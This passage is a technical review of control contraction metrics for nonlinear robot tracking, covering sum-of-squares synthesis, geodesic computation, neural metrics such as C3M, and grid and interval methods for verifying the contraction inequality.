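At a fixed degree d, the sum-of-squares problem grows polynomially with the number of variables n, with roughly nᵈ/d! monomials, although Tsukamoto and colleagues say that it grows exponentially with the number of variables and basis functions. The growth is still steep, and with 12 state variables Q already has about 600,000 independent entries. The grid does grow exponentially, and a regular one is rarely practical beyond about six dimensions.

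Sum-of-squares programming also needs polynomial dynamics, or rational ones after clearing denominators. Most robot models contain sines and cosines, so designers fit polynomials to them over a limited range and must account for the fitting error. Such fitting is not always practical. In simulations that Tsukamoto and colleagues summarize, a sum-of-squares method found good controllers for a planar drone and a quadrotor, but could not solve the problem for a Segway or for a drone landing close to the ground, whose model included a neural network for the air cushion under the rotors.

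If B consists of zeros above an identity block, C2 leaves fewer variables in W, which makes the program smaller. If B varies with the state, C2 ties the weights of different monomials together, and the program may have no solution in a low-degree basis.

### A three-state example

Manchester and Slotine tried the method on the system

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₃,  ẋ₂ = x₁² − x₂ − 2x₁x₃ + x₃,  ẋ₃ = −x₂ + u.

The first step was to linearize the model at the origin and compute a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the linear feedback that minimizes the integral of the squared state plus the squared input. An LQR is close to optimal near the origin but has no guarantee far from it. The calculation yields a matrix P and the feedback u = −BᵀPx.

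They then searched for W and ρ with λ = 0.5, allowing W to be quadratic in x₁ and x₂ and ρ to be quadratic in x₁. Two extra linear constraints, W(0) = P⁻¹ and ρ(0) = 2, made the new controller agree with the LQR near the origin. The program took about 0.4 seconds on a standard desktop computer.

From a starting state of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the two controllers behaved almost identically. From (9, 9, 9), the state converged under the CCM controller but diverged rapidly under the LQR after about two seconds. Leung and Manchester (2016), in *Nonlinear Stabilization via Control Contraction Metrics*, studied the same system and found that the boundary of the region where the LQR works is hard to guess. For example, the LQR succeeded from (5, 5, 5) but failed from (4, 4, 6).

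The system is easier to control than it looks, though. Let z = x₂ + x₁². Then ż = −z + x₃, and choosing u = v − x₁² gives ẋ₃ = −z + v. The model is linear in the variables (x₁, z, x₃), and a linear feedback v stabilizes it from any initial state. It misses the usual definition of feedback linearizable only because z − x₁ decays at rate 1 regardless of the input. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the program can find a metric without anyone first finding the change of variables, but weaker evidence about models for which no such change exists.

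The change of variables also explains why Manchester and Slotine's metric is not uniformly bounded and so gives no single overshoot R for the whole space. Near x₁ = 100, a small error in x₁ shifts z by 200 times as much. The metric does satisfy a growth condition that guarantees shortest paths exist, and R is finite on any bounded region.

### Computing the command

The metric and multiplier come from an offline calculation. While the robot is moving, the controller has to find the geodesic γ(s) from the reference, at s = 0, to the robot, at s = 1. Numerically it is easier to minimize the energy

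E = ∫₀¹ γ_sᵀM(γ)γ_s ds, with γ_s = ∂γ/∂s,

than the length, because the energy is smoother. The minimizing curve is the same, and its energy equals its length squared.

Leung and Manchester compute the geodesic by solving a small optimization problem. They write each state variable along the curve as a polynomial in the curve parameter s, start from a straight line, and adjust the coefficients until the energy stops falling. Three state variables and polynomials of degree 7 give 24 coefficients. A geodesic has constant speed under the metric, so they check the speed afterwards and raise the degree if it varies too much. This problem is simpler than model predictive control, which plans a whole future motion at every step, because the curve does not have to obey the robot's dynamics.

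With the geodesic in hand, the controller adds up the differential feedback along it:

u = u* − ½∫₀¹ ρ(γ)B(γ)ᵀM(γ)γ_s ds.

If M is constant, the geodesic is a straight line and only the integral remains.

There is also a way to use much less input. The energy changes at the rate

½ dE/dt = γ_s(1)ᵀM(x)(f(x) + B(x)u) − γ_s(0)ᵀM(x*)ẋ*.

(Manchester and Slotine print the right side with the opposite sign.) The guarantee needs only dE/dt ≤ −2λE, which is a single linear inequality in u. The controller can pick the smallest u that satisfies it, and a short formula gives this u without a solver. For tracking, the controller should instead minimize the correction u − u*, because the smallest u at x = x* is zero, which would not keep the robot on a moving reference.

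The inequality can allow much smaller inputs than the integral formula. In the two-variable example with the reference at rest at zero, the integral formula commands −505 at the state (0, 10). The energy there is 100, and with λ = 0.25 the inequality reduces to 10u ≤ −25, so u = −2.5 is enough. At (1, 10), the smallest input that satisfies the inequality is about −12.3, while the integral formula still commands −505. Both controllers have the same proven bound. The integral formula uses larger inputs because its multiplier has to make every small displacement along the curve shrink, while the inequality constrains only the curve's total energy.

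### Speed, and paths that are not unique

According to *Tube-Certified Trajectory Tracking for Nonlinear Systems with Robust Control Contraction Metrics*, finding the geodesic takes the most computation in such a controller. On a 2012 laptop, Leung and Manchester's method took about 8 milliseconds for the three-state system at (1, 1, 1) and 25 milliseconds at (9, 9, 9).

*Analysis of the Geometric Heat Flow Equation* (Gessow and Lopez, 2025) replaces the optimization with a differential equation that gradually pulls a curve taut, much as heat flow smooths out temperature differences. On the same system and a 2020 laptop, this method took 3 to 6 milliseconds, compared with 5 to 23 for the paper's own implementation of Leung and Manchester's method. The simulation recomputed the geodesic every 10 milliseconds of simulated time. On a real robot with that schedule, the older method would miss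 its deadline when the error is large, which is when correction matters most. These times are averages, and a control loop must also meet its deadline in the worst case.

The time needed to compute a geodesic also depends on the metric. On a test surface covered in bumps, Gessow and Lopez needed polynomials of degree 500 and about 150 seconds for a single geodesic, and the optimization took about 130 seconds. A valid metric that varies rapidly with the state can therefore make geodesics too slow to compute for control.

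Some pairs of points have more than one shortest path. Two points on opposite sides of a round hill, for example, have equally short paths around the left and the right. Each path gives its own command, so the feedback can jump when the robot crosses such a point. The cut locus consists of these points and some related ones where the feedback may not be smooth. It has zero volume, and Manchester and Slotine's theorem for continuous feedback assumes that the robot spends no measurable time on it. But near the cut locus, sensor noise alone may make the command switch back and forth.

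They also give a sampled version that avoids the assumption. It computes a shortest path at each sampling time, picking any one if there are several, and then simulates the motion of the entire curve until the next sample. The proof allows any sampling times but relies on this simulation, so the theorem doesn't cover a controller that holds the last command constant between samples.

A numerical method may also converge to a geodesic that is not the shortest. Gessow and Lopez prove that their curve always converges to some geodesic, but they do not claim that it is the shortest. Using a longer curve throughout preserves the rate λ and only increases the overshoot. Switching from a short curve to a longer one partway through breaks the bound, because the length jumps. Starting each search from the previous curve makes such jumps less likely.

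### Neural contraction metrics

*Neural Contraction Metrics for Robust Estimation and Control* (Tsukamoto and Chung, 2020) avoids both the polynomial basis and the online optimization. The method first looks for the metric that gives the smallest tube, meaning the smallest bound on steady-state tracking error, among those that satisfy the contraction inequality. This step is called CV-STEM, for convex optimization-based steady-state tracking error minimization.

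The overshoot R in the tube radius Rε/λ is √χ, where χ = m₂/m₁. Scaling the dual metric to W̄ = m₂W turns the eigenvalue limits into

I ⪯ W̄ ⪯ χI,

which is linear in both W̄ and χ. Minimizing χ is then a convex problem for each fixed λ. The designer can add a penalty on m₂, which limits the feedback gain. A heavier penalty gives gentler commands and a wider tube.

To do without geodesics, the method writes the error dynamics in a state-dependent linear form. For any smooth model there is a matrix A(x, x*, u*) such that

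f(x) + B(x)u* − f(x*) − B(x*)u* = A(x, x*, u*)(x − x*).

This is exact even for large errors. In the two-variable example, x₂² − x₂*² equals (x₂ + x₂*)(x₂ − x₂*), so x₂ + x₂* is the upper-right entry of A. The controller becomes

u = u* − BᵀM(x − x*),

which needs one matrix M and no path.

The drawback is that A depends on the reference, so M generally has to as well. The search for M then covers combinations of x, x* and u*, a much larger space than the states alone. Tsukamoto and colleagues also give a version in which M depends only on x, but the inequality then requires a higher contraction rate, and the increase grows with the overshoot √χ.

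Tsukamoto and Chung reduce the problem to a finite number of unknowns by solving it along simulated trajectories. At each time step the unknown is a single matrix W̄, and the difference between successive matrices approximates its rate of change. They repeat the calculation for several values of λ and keep the value that gives the smallest error bound.

The final step is to train a recurrent network on the sampled metrics. Each metric is factored as M = ΘᵀΘ, where Θ is upper triangular, and the network learns to output the entries of Θ. Any M rebuilt from such a Θ has no negative eigenvalues, even if the network's output is inaccurate. The trained network is called a neural contraction metric, and the controller evaluates it once per step during operation. In a simulation of a planar spacecraft with six state variables and eight thrusters, this controller kept the spacecraft within the tube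 and away from the obstacles despite disturbances, with much less computation than solving the optimization online.

The main weakness is that the optimization enforces the inequality only at the sampled steps, and only for the metric's change along the simulated motion. A disturbance can push the robot in another direction, along which the fitted metric may change at a very different rate.

Tsukamoto and colleagues prove how much error in the network is tolerable. If the network's metric is within Δ of the correct one everywhere in the region, and the norm of B is at most b, the rate falls from λ to

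λ − b²Δ√(m₂/m₁).

With λ = 0.5, b = 1 and eigenvalues of M between 0.1 and 10, as in the earlier example, the guarantee disappears once Δ reaches 0.05, which is half a percent of M's largest eigenvalue. At Δ = 0.025, the rate halves and the tube's radius doubles. The bound has to hold over the whole region, so a small average error on test data is not enough.

### Choosing a method and recognizing failure

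For a polynomial model with up to about six state variables, sum-of-squares programming is usually the best place to start, because a solution comes with a proof for every state it covers. It is worth trying a constant W first, since that makes geodesics trivial. Gridding suits small models with awkward functions, provided that some other argument covers the gaps. Neural contraction metrics suit larger models and slow onboard computers, but they leave more to verify afterwards. (Training the controller along with the metric, as Sun and colleagues do, gives up convexity.)

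If the program has no solution, the model may have no CCM, or λ may be too high, the basis too small or the region too large. The easiest test is to lower λ. Another is to impose the inequality only at the points of a grid. If this version has no solution for a given basis and λ, no metric in that basis can satisfy the inequality over the whole region, because the grid imposes only some of the constraints. If the grid version has a solution but the sum-of-squares version doesn't, a metric may still exist, and a higher degree or a smaller region is worth trying.

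An optimization program can also succeed but return a nearly useless metric. If the upper bound on M's eigenvalues is χ = 10,000 times the lower bound, the overshoot is √χ = 100, and at λ = 0.5 the tube has a radius of 200ε. Such a metric often comes with very high gains. It is sensible to rescale the state variables to similar ranges, then minimize χ at several values of λ. Raising λ tends to raise χ as well, so the narrowest tube, with the smallest √χ/λ, may lie at a moderate λ. Solvers satisfy constraints only to within a tolerance, so requiring the left side of the matrix inequality to be below a small negative multiple of the identity, rather than just below zero, leaves room for rounding errors.

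Missed deadlines show up only when the controller runs, and often only far from the reference, so timing tests should start from the largest errors the guarantee is meant to cover. If the geodesic solver runs out of time, the integral formula can still use its unfinished curve. That formula works with any smooth curve from the reference to the robot, at the same rate λ, as long as later curves don't get longer than the proof allows. The smallest-input formula is more sensitive to an unfinished curve, because its expression for dE/dt is correct only on a true geodesic.

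## Training the metric and the controller together

Tsukamoto and Chung compute their metrics first and then fit a network to them. C3M (Certified Control using Contraction Metric), introduced by Sun and colleagues in 2020, instead trains a metric network and a controller network together, using gradient descent to reduce violations of the contraction condition. The problem is no longer convex, so training can get stuck, but the model doesn't have to be polynomial and the controller doesn't need geodesics.

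### What goes into one training step

Each training example is a triple (x, x*, u*) of a robot state, a reference state and a reference input. Sun and colleagues drew 130,000 triples independently and uniformly from a chosen region and went through the set 20 times.

Training needs no simulated runs, or rollouts, because the contraction inequality is a condition on a single instant. For a given triple, the controller network supplies u and the model supplies ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u. The rate of change of the metric then follows from the chain rule:

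Ṁ = Σ (∂M/∂xᵢ) ẋᵢ.

The reference state x* doesn't have to come from a real reference trajectory, because if the inequality holds for every triple in the region, it holds along every reference that stays inside. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, requires running the robot or a simulator to observe the effects of the controller's commands.

The metric network outputs a square matrix C(x), from which the method builds the dual metric

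W = CᵀC + w̲I.

The product CᵀC has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of W is at least w̲, whatever the network's weights. W therefore has a positive definite inverse M, whose eigenvalues are at most 1/w̲. Sun and colleagues set w̲ = 0.1.

The controller is

u = u* + w₂ tanh(w₁(x − x*)),

where w₁ and w₂ are matrices that two more networks compute from x and x*. When x = x*, the correction is zero and the controller returns u*, again for any weights. Close to the reference, tanh is almost linear, and the controller acts like a linear feedback with gain w₂w₁.

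### The four loss terms

Let K = ∂u/∂x be the derivative of the controller with x* and u* held fixed. The closed-loop Jacobian is then F = A + BK, with A as in the weak CCM condition. The loss adds up violations of four requirements:

- The closed-loop inequality, Ṁ + FᵀM + MF + 2λM ⪯ 0. This is the contraction condition itself, and the convergence proof needs only this one.
- Condition C1, written in terms of W. It requires displacements that the inputs cannot affect to shrink under the drift alone.
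- Condition C2, applied only to those same unactuated directions. The penalty is the Frobenius norm of the left side, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The term drops out for models where the structure of W already guarantees the condition.
- An eigenvalue cap, W ⪯ w̄I. With w̄ = 10, the eigenvalues of M stay above 0.1, which keeps the overshoot R at 10 or less.

Three of these require some symmetric matrix S to have no negative eigenvalues. To turn that into a number, the method draws random unit vectors p and averages

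max(0, −pᵀSp).

Sun and colleagues print min where this formula has max. Their printed version is zero when a direction violates the requirement and negative when it doesn't, so minimizing it would not correct violations. *Neural Robust Control on Lie Groups Using Contraction Methods* (Lo, Qian and Liu, 2026) gives the working form.

Random vectors can miss a violation when there are many state variables. If S has one eigenvalue of −1 and the rest are +1, about one random vector in 45 reveals the violation in 9 dimensions, but only about one in 13,000 does in 24 dimensions. *Contraction-based Neural Control for Cooperative Aerial Payload Transportation with Variable-length Cables* (Lo, Qian and Liu, 2026) uses 1,024 vectors for a 24-dimensional system, which would miss this violation about nine times in ten. Computing the smallest eigenvalue of S is a better way to judge the trained result,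 because it always detects a violation and takes little computation at these sizes.

### Why the joint problem is hard

In theory the closed-loop term alone is enough, but it contains the product MBK, which multiplies the outputs of the two networks. The inequality is therefore not convex in M and K together, although it is close to convex in M when the controller is fixed, and K is easy to improve when the metric is fixed.

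Joint training is difficult because each network's gradient depends on the current output of the other, and early in training both outputs are poor. For example, the position x₁ and velocity x₂ of a cart on a track follow ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = u. If the metric starts at M = I, the position entry of the closed-loop matrix is 2λ for every gain, so no change to the controller can remove the violation. No metric can remove it if the gain starts at K = 0, because a velocity error then never decays.

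C1 gets around this because it doesn't contain K. For the cart with a constant W, it reduces to

W₁₂ < −λW₁₁.

This pushes the optimizer to couple position and velocity in the metric before the controller works well. Once the metric satisfies C1, a working gain exists for the controller network to learn.

In linear control, one can also remove the product by solving for W and Y = KW instead of M and K. This doesn't carry over directly to C3M, where K must be the derivative of a single controller function. Gains computed separately at each state usually don't satisfy this requirement.

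Sun and colleagues found that with the closed-loop term alone, the loss stayed high and only about 1% of samples satisfied the inequality. Adding the auxiliary terms C1 and C2 raised that share to nearly 100%. *Enhanced Robust Tracking Control* (2025) also adds the stronger conditions, on the grounds that the search space is otherwise too large. Lo and colleagues report that their networks had more trouble converging without such terms.

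Cho and colleagues point out that C1 and C2 are sufficient but not necessary, so training doesn't have to drive their violations to zero. A trained metric and controller that violate C2 slightly are still valid if they satisfy the closed-loop inequality everywhere.

Another approach starts from a controller that already works. The 2022 survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* describes an example in which one network imitates model predictive control (MPC) while a second network learns a contraction metric for the imitation. The imitating network tracked a trajectory that was not in its training data, even though it received only the current reference state and input, whereas the original MPC controller received one second of the future reference.

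### Results on nine robot models

Sun and colleagues tested C3M in simulation against sum-of-squares programming, MPC and reinforcement learning. They took the MPC controller from an open-source PyTorch library. The reinforcement learning controller used the same network architecture as C3M, and they trained it with proximal policy optimization for a million simulated steps.

The experiments used random references and starting errors for each model. Each run's score is the area under the curve of its tracking error over time, with the error divided by its initial value. For example, a run that kept its full initial error for 0.77 seconds and then had none would score 0.77. The table gives the 95th percentile of the scores for four of the models, with the computing time per control step in brackets.

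| Model | States, inputs | C3M | Sum-of-squares | MPC | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar drone | 6, 2 | 0.659 (0.41 ms) | 0.975 (3.4 ms) | 0.892 (1,968 ms) | 0.735 (0.41 ms) |
| Quadrotor | 9, 3 | 0.772 (0.40 ms) | 1.103 (12.6 ms) | 0.977 (3,535 ms) | 1.416 (0.40 ms) |
| Neural lander | 6, 3 | 0.588 (0.36 ms) | – | 0.713 (3,385 ms) | 0.793 (0.36 ms) |
| Segway | 4, 1 | 0.704 (0.29 ms) | – | – | 1.408 (0.29 ms) |

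A dash means the method could not handle the model. C3M had the smallest error on all four models, about 30% below sum-of-squares where both worked. The other five models were a car, a second quadrotor, a cart-pole, a pendulum and a two-link arm. C3M had clearly lower error than reinforcement learning on the second quadrotor (1.239 against 2.081) and the cart-pole. The two methods had nearly equal error on the pendulum and the arm, and reinforcement learning did slightly better on the car (0.275 against 0.290).

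C3M is fast because it only evaluates small networks, and the reinforcement learning controller takes exactly as long. The MPC times probably depend as much on the library as on the method. At 12.6 ms per step, the sum-of-squares controller could send the quadrotor about 79 commands per second, which may be enough for an outer control loop. That controller also came with a proof for its polynomial model, while the C3M scores come from sampled runs.

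The Segway, cart-pole and arm tests were easier than they sound. Their published settings fix the reference input at zero and start the reference at an equilibrium, so the reference never moves and the robot only has to return to a fixed pose. These results give little evidence about tracking a changing target, which is the reason for using contraction.

The neural lander's model includes a neural network, trained on data from a physical drone, for the ground effect (the air cushion under the rotors). Sun and colleagues treated this network as the true ground effect in both training and the simulated tests. The result therefore shows that C3M can handle a model with a network inside it, but it doesn't show how C3M performs when the learned model is wrong. *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* (2023) makes the more general point that methods for learning certificates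 typically assume precise knowledge of the dynamics and can perform worse when that knowledge is uncertain.

### Changes to the recipe since then

The largest change is that *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) evaluates the loss over boxes of states instead of sampled points. For each box, software computes guaranteed bounds on the contraction condition, and the loss penalizes the worst case within those bounds. If training brings the loss to zero, this proves that the condition holds at every state in the boxes.

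Training starts with a region one hundredth of the final size and enlarges it each time the loss reaches zero. For a quadrotor with 10 state variables, this took 644 seconds on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The final region covers positions within 10 meters of the origin, speeds up to 5 meters per second along each axis, and roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees.

Their controller is also simpler:

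u = π(x) − π(x*) + u*,

where π is a single network that takes only the state. It returns u* on the reference, like C3M's controller. Because the reference is not an input to the network, the search covers 10 dimensions instead of the 24 that x, x* and u* would need together. The price is that C2 has to hold exactly, in every direction, so that the reference terms cancel out of the contraction condition. They ensure this by letting the metric depend only on position and velocity, since the inputs drive the other four variables directly. The car with a free heading could not use this form, because it fails C2.

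The guarantee is rigorous but weak. The rate is λ = 0.1 per second and the eigenvalues of M lie between 1 and 50, so the overshoot is about 7.1. The bound takes almost 20 seconds to fall below the initial error, and the tube for a disturbance of size ε has a radius of 71ε. The proof also requires a margin around the reference that stays inside the region. Under the simple test that Harapanahalli and colleagues suggest, a hovering quadrotor may start only about 5 centimeters off its reference, because the roll and pitch limits leave little room. The test is conservative, since in their simulations the robot converged from random starting points all over the region, even when its path briefly left the region.

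In *Neural Robust Control on Lie Groups Using Contraction Methods*, Lo and colleagues instead change the objective by adding the disturbance to the closed-loop inequality and training a number α along with the networks. Once the initial error has decayed, α bounds the ratio of a chosen output's deviation to the size of the disturbance. They also describe the quadrotor's orientation with rotation matrices. With angles, +180 and −180 degrees are the same orientation but different inputs to a network, which may then give two different metrics for one physical state.

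Training on 131,072 samples gave α = 1.268 for an output that combines position with weighted inputs. In a simulated spiral flight with a disturbance of size 1, the output deviation stayed below 1.268. A controller trained without the disturbance terms and a standard hand-designed controller both exceeded that limit, but neither had been built to meet it. The comparison therefore shows the value of training for the quantity one cares about, but only in one simulated flight. α is a proven bound only if the inequalities also hold between the samples.

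In the same group's payload paper, Lo and colleagues applied the C3M loss to a larger system, in which three drones carry a rigid load on cables of variable length. The system's state has 24 dimensions, many more than any of the nine models from 2020, but training used only 8,192 samples and 15 passes. In the simulation they report, the load's tracking error came close to zero within about 20 seconds.

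*Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) still fits its metric to trajectories, which it simulates with a learned hydraulic model under both stable and unstable controllers. One term in its loss limits the overall size of the metric, and another keeps the eigenvalues away from zero. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) uses a verifier to search for states where the contraction inequality fails, then feeds those states back into training. It does this for systems without a control input, so it finds a metric but not a controller.

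### Choices to make before training

1. Rate. Sun and colleagues used values of λ from 0.5 for most models to 3 for the pendulum. A high rate may be impossible within the eigenvalue bounds. For the cart with a constant W, C1 and positive definiteness together require W₂₂ > λ²W₁₁, so the largest eigenvalue of W must be more than λ² times the smallest. Bounds of 0.1 and 10 allow a ratio of 100, which rules out any rate of 10 or more before training begins.

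2. Eigenvalue bounds. In C3M the lower bound on W holds by construction, but the upper bound is only a penalty that training may not fully satisfy. Any stated overshoot should therefore come from the eigenvalues of the trained metric. *Enhanced Robust Tracking Control* builds a lower bound into M instead, which leaves the upper bound on M to check.

3. Region. The region should cover the references, the errors and the inputs that the robot will meet, but no states where a metric cannot exist. For the car, Sun and colleagues sampled speeds between 1 and 2, which leaves out standstill.

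4. Number of samples. For the nine-state quadrotor, a triple (x, x*, u*) contains 21 numbers. A grid with just two points per axis would need about 2.1 million triples, or 16 times as many as C3M used. Whether the inequality holds between samples therefore depends on how smooth the networks are.

5. Network form. C3M's networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. The activation function should be smooth, because the loss already contains derivatives of both networks and training differentiates them again. Lo and colleagues also use spectral normalization, which limits how sharply each layer can respond to its input.

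### Signs of trouble

The average loss can be misleading because it also falls when the whole metric shrinks or when a few large violations turn into many small ones. A better check is to draw fresh samples and use eigenvalues to count how many satisfy the closed-loop inequality.

If C1 remains violated, the problem is probably in the metric. A lower rate, a looser eigenvalue cap or a smaller region may help, as with an infeasible convex program. If none of these helps, the model may have no CCM. Sun and colleagues encountered this with the three-variable car without drift. They trained with the closed-loop term alone, and the controller performed poorly.

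If C1 holds but the closed-loop inequality does not, the controller network is the more likely cause. A larger network, longer training or a smaller range of errors may help. It helps to plot the violations before changing any settings, because those that cluster around certain states, such as low speeds or the point where an angle wraps around, usually have a physical explanation.

Very large commands are another warning sign. The C3M loss does not limit the size of w₂, so a controller can satisfy the inequality with commands too large for the robot's motors to deliver.

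Good simulation results can hide all of these problems. Sun and colleagues found that a controller could bring every simulated run back to its reference even though the inequality failed at some points. They therefore proposed two checks to run after training, one based on Lipschitz constants and one on conformal prediction.

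## Verifying the contraction inequality over a whole region

A training loss of zero means that the contraction inequality held at every sampled triple (x, x*, u*). The convergence proof requires it to hold at every triple in the region, and samples cover very little of a region with many dimensions. For C3M's nine-state quadrotor, a triple contains 21 numbers. Suppose the inequality fails throughout a box that spans half the range of each number. The box fills 1/2²¹ of the region, about one part in two million, so there is a 94% chance that none of the 130,000 training samples lands in it.

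Testing on fresh samples has the same weakness. If 130,000 new samples all pass, one can be 95% confident that violations fill less than about 0.002% of the region. But a robot doesn't visit its states uniformly, and a task such as hovering may keep it inside that small fraction the whole time.

A proof must also cover the triples between the samples. Let h(z) be the largest eigenvalue of Ṁ + FᵀM + MF + 2λM at the triple z = (x, x*, u*). The inequality holds at z exactly when h(z) ≤ 0, so the proof needs an upper bound of at most 0 on h over the whole region.

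### Checking a grid with a Lipschitz constant

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its value changes by at most L times the distance between any two points. Lay a grid over the region so that every triple z is within a distance τ of some grid point zᵢ. Then

h(z) ≤ h(zᵢ) + Lτ.

If every grid point satisfies the inequality with a margin of at least Lτ, so that h(zᵢ) ≤ −Lτ, then h cannot be positive anywhere in the region.

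To find L, Sun and colleagues use the fact that the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix changes by no more than the norm of the change in the matrix. The matrix here is a sum of products. A product PQ has Lipschitz constant S_P L_Q + S_Q L_P, where S is an upper bound on a factor's norm and L is its Lipschitz constant. Applying this rule to each term and collecting the results gives

L = L_Ṁ + 2S_M(L_A + S_B L_K + S_K L_B) + 2L_M(S_A + S_B S_K + λ).

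The formula multiplies worst-case values that may occur at different states, so it usually gives a value far above the true constant. For the car, the norm of M is at most S_M = 10 and L_A is at most √6 at the top speed of 2, so the term 2S_M L_A alone contributes about 49.

Sun and colleagues carried out the check for the car and obtained L = 616.8. They report that it succeeded at a rate of λ = 0.1 for tracking errors within 0.1 in each coordinate. They give neither the margin nor the size of the grid, but a rough calculation shows what the check costs. The inequality depends on the car's four state variables, four tracking errors and the reference turning rate. If the networks ignore absolute position, seven numbers remain. With a margin of 1, every point has to lie within τ = 1/616.8, or about 0.0016, of a grid point. In seven dimensions this means a spacing of 2τ/√7, or about 0.0012,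 and roughly 5 × 10¹⁸ points. (If the networks do use absolute position, the count is about 10²⁷.)

The number of points falls with the seventh power of the margin, so a margin of 24 would reduce it to about 10⁹, which is feasible. But a margin that large is hard to get. When M's eigenvalues are at most 10, a matrix below −24I is also below −2.4M, so the true contraction rate would have to be at least 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.3 per second, while Sun and colleagues aimed for a rate of 1 when they trained the car.

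The verified claim is also much narrower than the simulation results. Errors in simulation went up to 1 in each coordinate, ten times as far as in the check. The check used a simpler controller, u = u* + k(x, x*)(x − x*), and covered only references with zero acceleration, so the car had to follow its path at constant speed. The constant L_Ṁ was only estimated, as the steepest gradient found at 10,000 random points. Its true value may be higher, so the result is good evidence for the inequality but not a proof.

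### Making the grid check rigorous

*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* describes a version without this gap for systems with no control input. For polynomial metrics, the software calculates an upper bound on L from the coefficients. It also rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down, so floating-point errors cannot turn a violation into a pass. A two-state polynomial example needed a grid of 4 million points, which took about half a second to check. A metric network with just six hidden neurons needed 64 million points and 11 seconds.

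The paper also extrapolates to more dimensions by assuming that the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant stays the same. The estimated number of points is 2.5 × 10⁵ for two states, 2.4 × 10¹¹ for four and 4.1 × 10¹⁷ for six. Real systems may have better or worse ratios, but with a budget of a billion evaluations, the method would become impractical between three and four states.

Verification can reject a valid metric because training and verification have different targets. On a coarse grid of 121 by 121 points, the check needed a larger margin than the training loss required, and in 19 of 20 runs training stalled while the verifier still rejected the metric. Raising the training target to match the verifier did not help, because the metrics gained margin by varying more steeply with the state. Their Lipschitz bounds grew by a factor of up to 10 million, and all 20 runs failed. On a grid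 of 2,001 by 2,001 points, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, so after a rejection it makes sense to refine the grid before retraining. A rejection proves a violation only if a lower bound on h is positive at some point.

### Bounding the inequality over boxes

The grid method applies a single worst-case slope to the whole region. Interval methods instead divide the region into boxes and bound each box separately. Given a range for each input of a neural network, the software computes bounds layer by layer. To find the upper bound on a neuron's input, it uses the upper bounds of incoming values with positive weights and the lower bounds of those with negative weights. An increasing activation function preserves order, so applying it to these bounds gives the bounds for the next layer. Similar steps bound the network's derivatives, and then each entry of the contraction matrix.

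These bounds get tighter as the boxes shrink, so the software can split only the boxes where the check fails. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis* rechecked three of its two-state metrics this way. Each check used between 47 and 121 boxes and took about a tenth of a second or less, compared with 3 seconds for the grid.

Once every matrix entry has a range, one still has to show that no matrix within those ranges has a positive eigenvalue. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) does this with a single matrix, whose diagonal entries are the upper bounds and whose off-diagonal entries are the largest absolute values in their ranges. If this matrix has no positive eigenvalue, neither does any matrix within the ranges. The test is fast, but it ignores the signs of the off-diagonal entries, so it can fail even when no matrix within the ranges has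 a positive eigenvalue. For example, a 3-by-3 matrix with every entry equal to −1 has no positive eigenvalue, but changing its off-diagonal entries to +1 produces an eigenvalue of 1.

Davydov trained a controller and metric for an inverted pendulum with this test in the loss, starting with 256 boxes. The final region covers angles up to 160 degrees from upright and angular velocities up to 5.33 radians per second. The published analysis sets the contraction rate to zero for simplicity, so as written it proves that the distance between trajectories under the metric never grows, but gives no rate at which it shrinks. The controller stabilizes a fixed position rather than tracking a reference.

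### Tighter bounds for a ten-state quadrotor

Interval methods have another weakness, the dependency problem. They treat each occurrence of a variable as independent. If x lies between 0 and 1, they bound x − x by −1 and 1, although the difference is always zero. The same quantities appear many times in the contraction matrix, so its bounds can be very loose.

Harapanahalli and colleagues reduce this problem by rearranging the calculation. They write the metric as M = ΘᵀΘ + aI, where a network outputs Θ and a is a positive constant, and bound the matrix

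G = a(F + λI) + Θᵀ[Θ̇ + Θ(F + λI)],

where F is the closed-loop Jacobian. G is not symmetric, but adding its transpose gives exactly the left side of the contraction inequality. So vᵀGv ≤ 0 for every vector v is the same condition as before. The advantage is that G combines Θ̇ and Θ(F + λI) before multiplying by Θᵀ, so terms that partly cancel can do so early.

They illustrate this with one state variable, a = 0 and λ = 0.5. Θ lies between 0.5 and 1, Θ̇ between −2 and −1.5, and F between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic on the usual expression gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which is inconclusive. On 2G, which is algebraically equal, it gives a range from −5 to 0, which proves the inequality.

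They also replace Davydov's eigenvalue test with an exact one. An n-by-n matrix whose entries each have a lower and an upper limit has 2^(n²) corners, more than 10³⁰ for n = 10. But for a given vector v, vᵀGv is largest when each entry Gᵢⱼ is at its upper limit if vᵢvⱼ is positive and at its lower limit if vᵢvⱼ is negative. The worst corner therefore depends only on the signs of v. Since v and −v give the same corner, there are at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ corners to check, or 512 for n = 10. Checking the eigenvalues at those corners covers every matrix within the limits.

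For the quadrotor, Harapanahalli and colleagues divided the region into 100 boxes by splitting only roll and pitch. Each box spans 4.5 degrees in each of those angles and the full range of the other eight variables. Checking the whole region takes about 100,000 eigenvalue calculations, while a grid with only ten points per axis would have 10 billion points. They bounded the networks with CROWN, a method whose bounds are linear functions of the inputs instead of constants, which preserves more of the dependencies.

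The number of corners still doubles with every added state variable, so the 24-dimensional payload system that Lo and colleagues trained would have 17 million corners per box. Floating-point rounding errors could also matter, because training moves on as soon as the loss reaches zero, and the largest eigenvalue may then be extremely close to zero. Harapanahalli and colleagues don't discuss this, but requiring a small negative margin in the loss would address it.

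Their tracking law, u = π(x) − π(x*) + u*, needs no geodesic because the controller's gain, K = ∂π/∂x, is the derivative of a single function π. The small corrections along any path from x* to x therefore add up to π(x) − π(x*). In the original CCM method, K need not be the derivative of any function, so the sum of the corrections can depend on the path, and the controller has to find a geodesic.

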